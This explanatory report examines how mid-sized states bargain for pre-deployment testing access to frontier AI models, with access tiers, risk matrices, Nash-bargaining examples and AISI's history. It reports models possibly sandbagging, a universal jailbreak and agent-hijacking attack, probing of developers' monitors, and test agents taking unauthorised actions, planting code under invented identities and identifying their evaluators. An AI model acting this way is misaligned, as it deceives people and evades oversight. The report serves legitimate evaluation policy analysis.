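# How mid-sized states bargain for pre-deployment testing access to frontier AI models

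## What pre-deployment testing access is and which states seek it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers test each new model before releasing it to the public. Pre-deployment testing access is the permission and technical means for an outside body to run its own tests during that period. Since 2023, a number of governments have set up institutes to do this. The best known are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, called CAISI until it became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so most governments that want early access have to ask a foreign company for it.

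*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes pre-deployment evaluation as testing a model before release, usually on development checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), to find dangerous capabilities or gaps in its safeguards. The tested model may therefore differ from the released one, because the developer can continue training after the testers report their results.

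Testing a model before release gives a government warning time that it would not get by waiting to buy a subscription. This matters most for cyber-attacks. A model that finds flaws in software can help an intruder as readily as a defender, and a government that learns of this ability some weeks ahead can search its own systems first. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described work of this kind in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, frontier models had found over a thousand possible weak points in two government trials, and the teams were trying to shorten the time it takes to patch them.

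Marta Granados Hernández, a Google public policy fellow writing for the think tank CEPA, observes that governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified assessments from Washington. Early testers can also informally influence a model's safeguards. By her account, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 before its 2025 release that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them. AISI had no power to require those fixes. If it had found the weaknesses a month after release, millions of people would already have had the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download, it cannot correct the copies people have already downloaded.

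### What access consists of

Two governments can both claim "access" and mean very different things by it.

How much time evaluators need with a model depends on the test. An automated set of questions takes hours to run. A human uplift study, which compares how far people get with a harmful task with and without the model, needs volunteers and usually takes weeks. There is no agreed minimum testing period. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which binds only the developers that sign it, commits them to give independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as sufficient.

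The version of the model matters at least as much. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then add filters around it. If testers receive only that version, a refusal shows that the safeguards held on that occasion, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Testers therefore need a copy with the safeguards weakened or removed to measure the model's abilities, as well as the version customers will get to measure the safeguards. The US centre said in May 2026 that developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none, according to *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* (Avcıoğlu, 2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that the newest American agreements allow testing in classified environments, which helps when the test questions are secret.

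Then comes depth. Hurel and colleagues use a scale with three steps, which they take over from earlier research:

- Black-box access lets testers send queries and read the final answers. They see basic documentation and nothing of the model's inner workings.
- Grey-box access opens part of the interior. Testers may see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, the raw record of its reasoning before an answer, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the results of the developer's own tests. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on data of their choice.
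- White-box access covers everything: weights, architecture, training data, and internal documents on design decisions and security.

The depth of access affects what a test can establish. Suppose a model fails at a task that would help someone build a weapon. It may lack the skill, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or it may be holding back, a possibility that evaluators now take seriously. Testers often can't distinguish these cases from the model's final answers alone. They sometimes can from its reasoning record, and fine-tuning can draw out a skill that ordinary prompts miss. Stephen Casper and others, cited by RUSI, argue that black-box testing can misidentify the causes of a model's behaviour and that rigorous audits need white-box access. A government that can only query a model therefore sees only the capabilities it manages to elicit, which are a lower bound on what the model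 can do.

The last component is the right to publish findings. A contract or a memorandum of understanding (MOU, a written statement of intent that usually has no legal force) normally sets the terms of access, which can also cover publication. Hurel and colleagues recommend contractual terms that include agreements on responsible disclosure, a deadline for telling the developer about dangerous dual-use abilities, and the destruction of data afterwards. These are sensible security practices, but a clause that let the developer delay or veto publication could keep the findings from everyone except the testing government, including its allies. AISI does publish evaluations. CEPA notes that the one on Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, appeared within a week.

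### Deeper access, greater security risk

Developers have reason to withhold access to a model's internals, and RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix is the most systematic attempt so far to assess how strong that reason is. The matrix pairs types of access, from plain queries to access to the computing infrastructure, with types of harm that could follow if a tester abused the access or someone broke into the tester's systems. It rates most of these combinations. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps appreciably, and "low" means that it contributes little or indirectly.

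The matrix gives query access one high rating, for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. It gives a medium rating to copying a model by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Read access to the model's internals brings two high ratings, for theft of the weights and for accidental exposure. Write access, which allows testers to alter the internals, brings four: tampering with the model, removal of its safeguards, use of the model to do harm, and access that continues after the agreed period. Hurel and colleagues call write access the riskiest kind.

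Risk does not always rise with the depth of access. Jailbreak risk rates high for queries but only medium for reading the model's internals. A file of evaluation results, which gives its holder no part of the model, rates high for accidental exposure, presumably because it lists known weak spots. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts increase the risk at every depth. The paper concludes that every kind of access carries risk and needs controls.

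The paper's ratings are indicative. They come from published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts, some of them from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers and expressly excludes government regulators, so applying it to a body like AISI is an inference. A state institute may have vetted staff and secure buildings that a small research firm lacks. But it is also an obvious target for spies, and from Washington's point of view a foreign government would hold the copy of the weights. The basic trade-off still applies, since a developer that hands over the weights puts its whole investment at risk, rather than accepting the delay of another fortnight of testing.

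### Which states count as mid-sized

This report concerns states that want pre-deployment testing access but have no frontier developer of their own to ask. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers the most usable definition of these states. It defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate model development, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how others deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. This report uses "mid-sized state" in the same sense.

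The list of twenty is based on position in the AI economy rather than wealth or military strength, so it includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru alongside Germany, Japan and Australia. It also counts the European Union as a separate jurisdiction. For this list, a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer if any company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026 and on outside estimates, trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models but fall below that threshold.

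Britain is hard to classify. Schwab and colleagues include it among the mid-sized states, and *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, describes it as home to no major AI developer. Yet Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, was founded in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there. The description is consistent with this only if the developer is taken to be DeepMind's American parent, Alphabet. That seems the better reading for questions of access, because Alphabet is subject to American law and pressure, and because Google DeepMind signed a testing agreement with the US Commerce Department in May 2026, as Microsoft and xAI did. The London headquarters still helps Britain, since AISI recruited from DeepMind's staff and British ministers have a large AI employer in their own capital, which their counterparts in Canberra and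 Ottawa lack. Britain is best seen as a mid-sized state with an unusual asset, so what worked for London may not work elsewhere.

Many of these states have already set up bodies to test AI models. CEPA lists the founding members of the international network of safety institutes, launched in 2024, as the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia, and reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes too. Having an institute does not guarantee access to models. Schwab and colleagues found that one jurisdiction after another built the capacity to evaluate models but put off requiring developers to submit to evaluation. Of the eleven jurisdictions in their sample with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds.

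### Bletchley and the dispute of 2024

The practice goes back to Britain in 2023, as does the argument over what the companies promised. On 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, then prime minister Rishi Sunak told the press that governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

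The written outcome is much weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement on the session, lists ten national governments, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. These participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models and "acknowledged" that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing. The statement does not commit any company to hand over a model. It also does not specify a notice period, the model version, the depth of access or what happens if a company declines.

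In the Bletchley text, governments recognise a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", and these tests should take place both before and after deployment. For an American model, that role would fall to the US government. Other governments are partners "as appropriate". They remain responsible for protecting their own citizens, and they may expect to hear the results, where sharing is safe, if the model will be on sale in their territory. Read literally, the founding document of British pre-deployment testing gives Britain no first claim on any model from California. In September 2026, a US official told Politico that new models should go to American testers first because "they're American companies". The Bletchley wording had ruled out little of what he was asking for.

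Other accounts do report a promise. A Time article on Matt Clifford, who led the British negotiations, says several developers agreed to give "priority access" for safety testing in a first round of deals in June 2023, and nine companies agreed at the summit to share their models with government institutes before deployment. Another Time article says Sunak secured prerelease access from three chief executives in person some months before the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* says Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed themselves before Bletchley. In November 2023, TechFinitive's *Governments vow to safety test AI. Now for the tricky bit* repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft would submit their products for testing. These accounts differ on who promised and when, and none quotes the text of a commitment. "Priority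 access" also need not mean access before release.

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released models without letting Britain's AI Safety Institute test them first, and that only Google DeepMind had given it early access. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then its strongest model. Its co-founder Jack Clark said that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

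On the written record, the companies did not break their word, because the chair's statement contains no such promise. But Clark's reply suggests that someone had promised something, since he spoke of difficulty when the obvious defence would have been that Anthropic had never agreed. Most likely, several executives said yes to Sunak in general terms, nobody wrote down what they had agreed to, and the prime minister then announced the most generous version. The UK government press release on the statement also took a generous view, hailing a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for the safety of frontier models.

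Before it changed its name in February 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that it had conducted several pre-deployment tests and had begun joint testing with its American counterpart. In September 2025, Hersey (2025) wrote in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that there was still no rulebook obliging developers to share their models for evaluation.

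### Who has access in late 2026

Only two governments in the table below have a well-documented record of testing unreleased models, and one of them is the government of the developers' home country, the United States. By May 2026 the American centre had agreements with five developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, these agreements were voluntary and the centre had no permanent basis in law.

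Britain has a longer record of pre-deployment testing than any other mid-sized state, but its access is less secure than it looked a year ago. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to Mythos 5.1. Later in September, Politico cited unnamed sources in reporting that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until American testers had finished. In October, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others.

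For the remaining governments, the evidence is mostly about institutions and rules. Schwab and colleagues record what official instruments require and say that they do not observe what happens in practice. "Not established" in the table therefore does not mean that no test took place, because an institute can test under confidentiality terms without disclosing it. They find binding evaluation provisions that apply to model developers only in the EU and South Korea, although their abstract lists only the EU as having such a duty. Even the EU's rule requires the developer to test but does not require an outsider to take part.

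| Government | Tests on record | Promised or provided for on paper | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models, according to Avcıoğlu | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Which unreleased models the total includes, and how early the centre received them |
| United Kingdom | GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra before release; Claude Mythos; Gemini 4 Argon under evaluation in October 2026 | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Full terms; which other new models AISI now has; how long US consent will last |
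| European Union | Not established | Binding duty on developers to test the riskiest models; access for external evaluators under the Code of Practice; funding for an EU testing capacity by 2027 | Whether the EU's AI Office has examined any model before release |
| Japan | Not established | A safety institute that works with developers by agreement; test requirements for suppliers of generative AI to the government | Whether any agreement covers unreleased models |
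| South Korea | Not established | An evaluation provision in the 2025 Framework Act; a safety institute without enforcement powers | Whether the institute receives models before release |
| Canada | Not established | A 2026 strategy that commits the government to expand its institute; a voluntary code that the major frontier developers have not signed | Whether any developer has granted early access |
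| Australia | Not established | A non-binding agreement; proposals for legal duties; a safety institute without enforcement powers | Whether the agreement has led to a test before release |
| Singapore | Not established | A 2023 undertaking that the government will test frontier models; published testing methods that bind nobody | Whether it tests before release or after |
| India | Not established | Non-binding governance guidelines; a safety institute without enforcement powers; no part in the Bletchley testing statement | Whether it has sought early access from any developer |

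## What each side gains, risks and can fall back on

A mid-sized state that has to ask for early access must give the developer reasons to agree. The testing itself provides some of them. The state can add inducements such as contracts or investment, or put the developer at a disadvantage if it refuses. How much inducement or pressure the state needs depends on how the tests benefit the developer, what burdens they impose on it, and what each side can fall back on if the talks fail.

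### What a developer gains from a government tester

The company's most concrete gain is knowledge it lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside testers may be particularly helpful in classified or highly specialised areas, where developers may have neither the data nor the expertise. For example, a government can let its own testers use secret files on weapons programmes when they design their questions, whereas a virologist hired by a company normally couldn't see those files. The Forum adds that outside specialists spare a developer from keeping large permanent teams for every possible risk.

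OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the US centre tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, in July 2025. The centre found two security flaws and at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Early access had helped the centre understand the product, but it attacked the released version. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of government testing without granting early access.

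Anthropic reports a larger repair in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company says government testers built a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any harmful request. Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

Credibility is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside tests as a protection against "self-confirmation" and a way to build trust. Customers and legislators have good reason to discount a company's assurances about its own product. But OpenAI offers to pay private testers, though some decline, and the contract excerpts it has published require testers to get its written approval before publishing findings on unreleased models. Although OpenAI says payment never depends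 on the results, a state institute that takes no fee and decides for itself what to publish would be more credible.

Developers can also gain goodwill with governments. OpenAI writes that testing partnerships show governments the state of the technology and help them develop "technically-grounded best practices". A developer whose engineers talk to officials every week has a chance to shape what those officials later ask of the whole industry.

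These accounts all come from companies that were advertising their cooperation. The specific repairs they describe are the most believable part, because companies don't like to admit that outsiders broke their defences. The claims about trust deserve less weight, and no developer has said what it would give up to gain that trust.

### What a developer pays

The same announcements show that testing takes up the companies' staff time. From May to August 2025, OpenAI's technical teams met with AISI's about once a week. OpenAI built special configurations for the tests, supplied prototypes of unreleased safeguards and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases and handed over internal documents and versions of its models with no protections. Much of this work falls in the weeks before a launch, when the engineers who understand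 the model are busiest.

Leaks are the larger worry. Hurel and colleagues call the risks of outside access "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised" and observe that developers restrict access as a result. Developers that can't estimate a risk to their most valuable property will probably assume the worst.

Tests can also go wrong while the tester has the model, and if the model attacks a stranger's computer, its developer shares the blame whoever set up the test. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and disabled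 the developer's cyber safeguards. A human rejected the code and investigators found no harm outside the test, but Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations. OpenAI reported a similar problem at Irregular, a private testing company, where a configuration error gave models access to the public internet during an exercise that should have been sealed off.

Developers are least open about two risks, delay and precedent. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that thoroughly replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, but doesn't say how long a launch might be delayed. Each government that gets access also makes the next one harder to refuse, though the evidence that developers worry about this is indirect. OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the US federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems,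 because no single American state can match its expertise, resources and access. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI looks forward to evidence that institutions in different countries can reuse and trust. A company that would rather not have fifty states test its models presumably doesn't want twenty countries to do so either.

### What happens if they fail to agree

The developer has a strong outside option, meaning what it gets without an agreement, because it can release the model anyway. It has its own safety teams, it can hire private evaluators, and an American company can point to tests by the US centre. CEPA mentions two private evaluators. METR in Berkeley tests whether models can replicate themselves, and Apollo Research in London looks for deception and scheming. Neither can offer classified knowledge or the credibility of a government's name, but they are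 a reasonable substitute for government testing for many purposes.

If negotiations fail, the state can usually still test the model on release day or rely on other people's results, and its citizens can use the product in the meantime. It loses only warning time. Its position becomes far worse if the dispute also leaves it without the product. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers are exceedingly unlikely to build frontier models of their own, that open-source models usually trail the frontier by a generation, and that weaker AI would hurt a country's business, administration and defence. He also co-wrote a report on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies, so he writes as an advocate of imports. He concedes that it is uncertain how much a one-generation gap would harm a country. Even so, it would make little sense to accept that gap for the chance to test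 a model a few weeks early.

### The bargain in numbers

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1950. In the simplest case, where one side can compensate the other on a scale both accept, each party gets the value of its outside option plus half of what agreement adds. Nash derived this rule from a few conditions, including that the parties leave no joint gain unused and that two sides in identical positions do equally well.

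Suppose that early access is worth 10 to a state. By granting it, the developer loses 6 in time, risk and delay, and gains 2 in useful findings and credibility. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the state offers nothing, the developer refuses because agreeing would leave it with a net loss of 4. But the state would gain 10, so the deal would create a surplus of 6. An equal split gives each side 3. The state would then have to offer inducements worth 7, which would turn the developer's loss of 4 into a gain of 3 and leave the state with the remaining 3.

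In the formal version, the chosen deal maximises the product of the two gains. With an inducement *t*, the state gains 10 − *t* and the developer gains *t* − 4. These gains always add up to 6, so their product is largest when they are equal, at *t* = 7.

Each lever changes a different number:

| Illustrative case | Inducement the state must add | State ends with | Developer ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
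| Starting case | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise raises the developer's benefit from 2 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Refusal costs the developer 4 and the state 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal costs the developer 1 and the state 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Home government imposes a penalty of 12 for sharing | No deal | 0 | 0 |

If the state's testers are expert enough to raise the developer's benefit to 7, the developer gains a net 1 from agreeing even before any inducement, and the surplus grows from 6 to 11. Each side gets 5.5, so the inducement falls by 2.5, to 4.5. The state's expertise adds 5 in value, and the state keeps half of that because it splits the surplus with the developer. On this deal alone, the expertise is worthwhile if it costs the state less than 2.5, but an institute such as AISI can spread its costs over many models.

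A threat works differently, because it worsens what happens without a deal. If, in the starting case, the state will penalise a refusal in a way that leaves the developer worse off by 4 and the state by 1, an agreement also saves both sides those losses. Compared with a breakdown, the state then gains 11 − *t* and the developer gains *t*. These gains are equal when *t* is 5.5, so the inducement falls by 1.5, half the difference between the two losses. If both sides lost the same amount, whether 4 or 40, the inducement would stay at 7.

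Threatening to ban the product can worsen the terms for a state with few customers. Suppose a ban would lose the developer sales worth 1 and deprive the state's firms and agencies of a tool worth 5 to them. If the developer believes the threat, the inducement rises from 7 to 9, because the state now needs the agreement more urgently than the developer does. The developer may well not believe it, since carrying out the ban after a refusal would only add to the state's losses, and the inducement then returns to 7. Threatening exclusion can therefore help states whose market matters more to the developer than the product matters to them.

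The timing of the loss matters too. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky argued in 1986 that users of Nash's bargaining solution should look at how each side fares while talks are deadlocked, rather than simply using what each would get by walking away for good. On that view, a fine that grows every week during the dispute affects the terms more than a ban that would take effect only after talks had failed.

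The developer's home government can also prevent a deal. If Washington would impose a penalty of 12 on the developer for sharing the model, through lost contracts or new restrictions, the developer needs 16 to break even, but the state values access at only 10. Expertise alone doesn't close the gap, because the penalty exceeds the surplus of 11 that expertise created. Nor does the threat of losses of 4 for the developer and 1 for the state, because the developer would still need at least 12 and the state would offer at most 11. Expertise and the threat together would, on paper, allow a deal with an inducement anywhere from 7 to 11. But the home government can raise the penalty or forbid the transfer outright, as the reported American request of September 2026 came close to doing. At that point the state needs to negotiate with the home government, because the developer can no longer offer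 access.

### Why later testers are worth less

Suppose, again for illustration, that competent institutes from several states test the same model, and that each independently finds 70% of its serious faults. The developer already knows about most of the faults the second institute finds, so the second adds only 70% of the 30% that the first missed, or 21% of the total. The third adds 6.3%.

The developer's burden doesn't shrink in the same way, because every new institute needs its own meetings, configurations and secure copy or connection. If each institute has a 2% chance of leaking something important, the chance that at least one of five does so is nearly 10%. Suppose also that the benefit of 7 in the expertise case comes entirely from the faults found. A second, equally skilled institute then brings the developer 2.1, and its government must add about 6.95 to get the access that the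 first got by adding 4.5. For the third, the figure is about 7.7. The US centre is the natural first tester of an American model, which puts even AISI second, and a government that founds an institute in 2026 hoping to repeat Britain's success of 2023 comes later still.

The 21% figure assumes that the testers work independently and search for the same faults. If they all use the same published methods, they will miss the same things, and the second tester will add less. The second adds more if it looks where the first could not. For example, a filter that stops a dangerous request in English may let it through in Swahili. A country's electricity grid engineers also know which of the grid's control systems are old and exposed, which a tester in Washington could not easily guess.

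Language expertise gives a state a weaker claim to pre-deployment testing access than infrastructure does. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that before launching GPT-4o it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries. The language gap is therefore real enough for the company to spend money on, but it can fill that gap by recruiting individuals. Recruitment won't give it access to a national grid, so a government that offers tests against realistic copies of its own infrastructure has something much scarcer to trade.

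Repeating tests also has some value in itself. The Frontier Model Forum notes that confidence in a conclusion grows when several independent parties reach it by different methods. That helps a developer's credibility even if the second tester finds nothing new. But it doesn't require many separate bargains. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes direct partnerships with the American and British institutes, and mentions work with other countries' institutes alongside an effort to develop shared methods through their International Network. This looks like what a company would do if it saw most of the value in its first two testers.

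### Does the state's position improve with time?

A government might hope that its bargaining position will improve once a developer has built up a business in the country. The economist Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) gave the best-known account of such a change, which became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company opens a mine, the host state needs its capital and skill, so the company can demand good terms. Once the company has dug a mine it can't move, the host can raise taxes or rewrite the contract, because the company will put up with a great deal before abandoning its investment.

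AI developers have sunk enormous sums, mostly outside the countries that want early access. The weights are a file, and the company can serve a foreign customer from a data centre almost anywhere. A developer that withdraws from a mid-sized market loses future sales there but keeps its model. Vernon's argument fits where a developer or its partners have invested in buildings and machines, and to a lesser degree where it employs people it would struggle to move, as Google DeepMind does in London.

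In other respects, the host's bargaining position weakens over time. Its companies and ministries build their work around a model, retrain their staff and let older systems lapse, and they can't recover those costs. Leicht compares the later risks to a software vendor that raises its prices, an oil cartel that restricts supply, and a state that cuts off its customers altogether. He points out that a country can't stockpile AI capability as it can oil, and recommends using several suppliers and keeping a weaker model in reserve.

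Pre-deployment testing access loses its value even sooner. The right to test a model before release is worthless once the model is out, and access to the next model requires a new decision. The tester's earlier findings don't oblige the developer to grant access again, since it has already fixed the problems. Vernon's mining ministers rarely faced such uncertainty about how long an outcome would last. Ticong notes that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5, which the developer had otherwise restricted to selected US organisations, but then didn't receive Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express reports that when journalists asked Narayan how long the access regained in October 2026 would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

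### Bargaining at two tables

The home government has interests and can change its mind, but the penalty of 12 treats it as a fixed obstacle. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described such bargaining as a two-level game, in which a government negotiates with foreigners at one table and with its own legislature, agencies and interest groups at another. It can sign only an agreement that is acceptable at both. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set". The larger each side's win-set, the more likely the two overlap. But a negotiator with a small win-set can honestly say "my parliament will never accept that", and may get a better deal as a result, if the talks don't collapse.

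Putnam's theory fits the talks between London and Washington fairly well. American officials have to satisfy security agencies that want to examine models first and companies that want to sell abroad. British ministers also face pressure at home. According to NDTV Profit, some British politicians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to regulate American developers more strictly. The theory suggests that this pressure could help a British negotiator, who could warn that Parliament would legislate if voluntary access failed. No public account shows that Narayan used this argument. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

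Putnam's two-level game fits the developer's position less well. His negotiators are governments, and domestic constituents ratify their agreements. Here a company signs the agreement and its government decides, sometimes much later and model by model, whether the company may honour it. Putnam's idea of involuntary defection still applies, in which a party doesn't choose to break its word but can't deliver because it failed to win approval at home. If Washington stops a developer from sharing a model, punishing the developer hurts a company that may have been willing to share. A fine would influence Washington only if American officials cared about the company's losses.

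### Where the model falls short

Splitting the surplus equally assumes equal bargaining strength, which is generous to most mid-sized states. If the developer were patient enough to take two thirds of the surplus in the starting case, the inducement would rise from 7 to 8. The example also assumes that an inducement is worth exactly as much to the developer as it costs the state. But planning permission for a data centre might be worth far more to the developer than it costs the treasury, and that difference can make a deal possible where cash would not.

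Neither side knows exactly what the other stands to gain or lose. A developer has an incentive to exaggerate its fear of leaks, and the state has little way to check. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, it gave the institute no explanation, according to Bloomberg. The reason could have been American pressure, the accidents in testing a few weeks earlier, or a judgement that AISI's help was no longer worth the effort. Each reason calls for a different response from London, which cannot tell from the refusal alone which one applies.

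Looking at a single bargain also leaves out the parties' expectation that they will work together again. Anthropic says that its work with the two institutes began with consultations and grew into continuing access at various stages of development. OpenAI finds that long collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". A state may therefore accept poor terms on the first model, because its testers will know the developer's systems better by the third. It also has a strong reason to guard the first model, since a leak would end its access to later ones, and this lowers the developer's risk. A government that expects many more disputes can also have reason to impose a ban that isn't worthwhile in the current one, because developers will then be more likely to believe its next threat.

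Developers also act on motives other than profit. Some of their staff want outside scrutiny because they are afraid of what they are building, and they think a test that finds a dangerous fault is worth having even if it delays a sale. Loyalty to a home government matters too. In a paper on security for its programme of partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI writes that "working closely with the U.S. government best advances democratic AI". A company that believes this may put American testers first even if it would face no penalty for doing otherwise.

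Governments also have mixed motives. Burnham has presented Britain as one of the "honest brokers" between the nations that police AI, and having an institute with early access supports that claim regardless of what the institute finds. If much of the 10 in the example comes from prestige, a minister may accept brief access to a heavily guarded model as long as he can announce it.

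## What technical expertise buys

AISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, and it cannot approve or ban one. Even so, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the institute, reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers (DSIT, 2026). No other mid-sized state has a comparable record. Britain gained this access by quickly building a team whose work the developers found useful, though politics and timing also helped.

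### How AISI became a tester that developers invited in

In spring 2023, when hardly any government employed people who could test a frontier model, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that early political support and freedom to operate mattered, in addition to money and talent.

In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the AI Security Institute announced that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, taken on 23 new researchers and begun pre-deployment testing. By May it had more than 30 researchers and plans for an office in San Francisco. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, later recruits also came from OpenAI and Anthropic, many of them for lower pay. People who have trained frontier models know which version to ask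 for and which internal documents to read, and they often deal with former colleagues at the developer.

Access and expertise grew together, which makes it hard to tell how much one caused the other. AISI was still tiny when it began testing, so its early access must have come mostly from the goodwill generated at Bletchley. In April 2024, Politico could find only one developer, Google DeepMind, that had given it early access. In June, Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. AISI passed the results to its new American counterpart, so American backing can't fully explain why Anthropic, at least, gave it access.

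Links to the intelligence services gave AISI knowledge of threats that private testers lack. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, describes some of the staff as coming from British intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, who led the institute in 2025, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to *AI Security Institute*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki. Bradley also attributes the strength of Britain's partnership with Washington to its membership in the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But Canada and Australia are members too, and neither has a documented test of an unreleased model.

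AISI also built tests that companies did not have. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* quotes AISI's account of how its cyber tests have grown harder since 2023. AISI first questioned chatbots, then used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text, and later built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. By July 2026, AISI was also attacking the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own AI agents. Developers rarely show these monitors to outsiders, so access to them is probably better evidence of trust than early access to a product they are about to sell.

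AISI's record on secure facilities is weaker. In April 2026 the institute disclosed that an agent in one of its test environments had inferred which organisation was running it and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures. After the more serious incident that summer, it described how it had changed the security of its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained. Developers had evidently judged that AISI's help was worth the security risk.

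### Budget and staff

Official figures for the institute's annual budget start with 2025/26, in the spending plans DSIT (2025) published in October. The staff figures come from AISI's progress reports and DSIT's annual report.

| Financial year | AISI budget | Staff on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | Not established by year; £100m announced for the taskforce | 23 new researchers by February 2024 |
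| 2024/25 | Not established | More than 30 researchers in May 2024 |
| 2025/26 | £66m | More than 100 technical staff |
| 2026/27 | £60m | Not established |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £60m a year | Not established |

DSIT explained that the £60 million a year would "maintain current operations". The plan was therefore a 9% cash cut followed by a freeze, while the models would need increasingly elaborate tests. In October 2026, HM Treasury then announced a further £120 million for AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how many years. Spread evenly over the four years to 2030, it would raise the annual budget by half, to £90 million.

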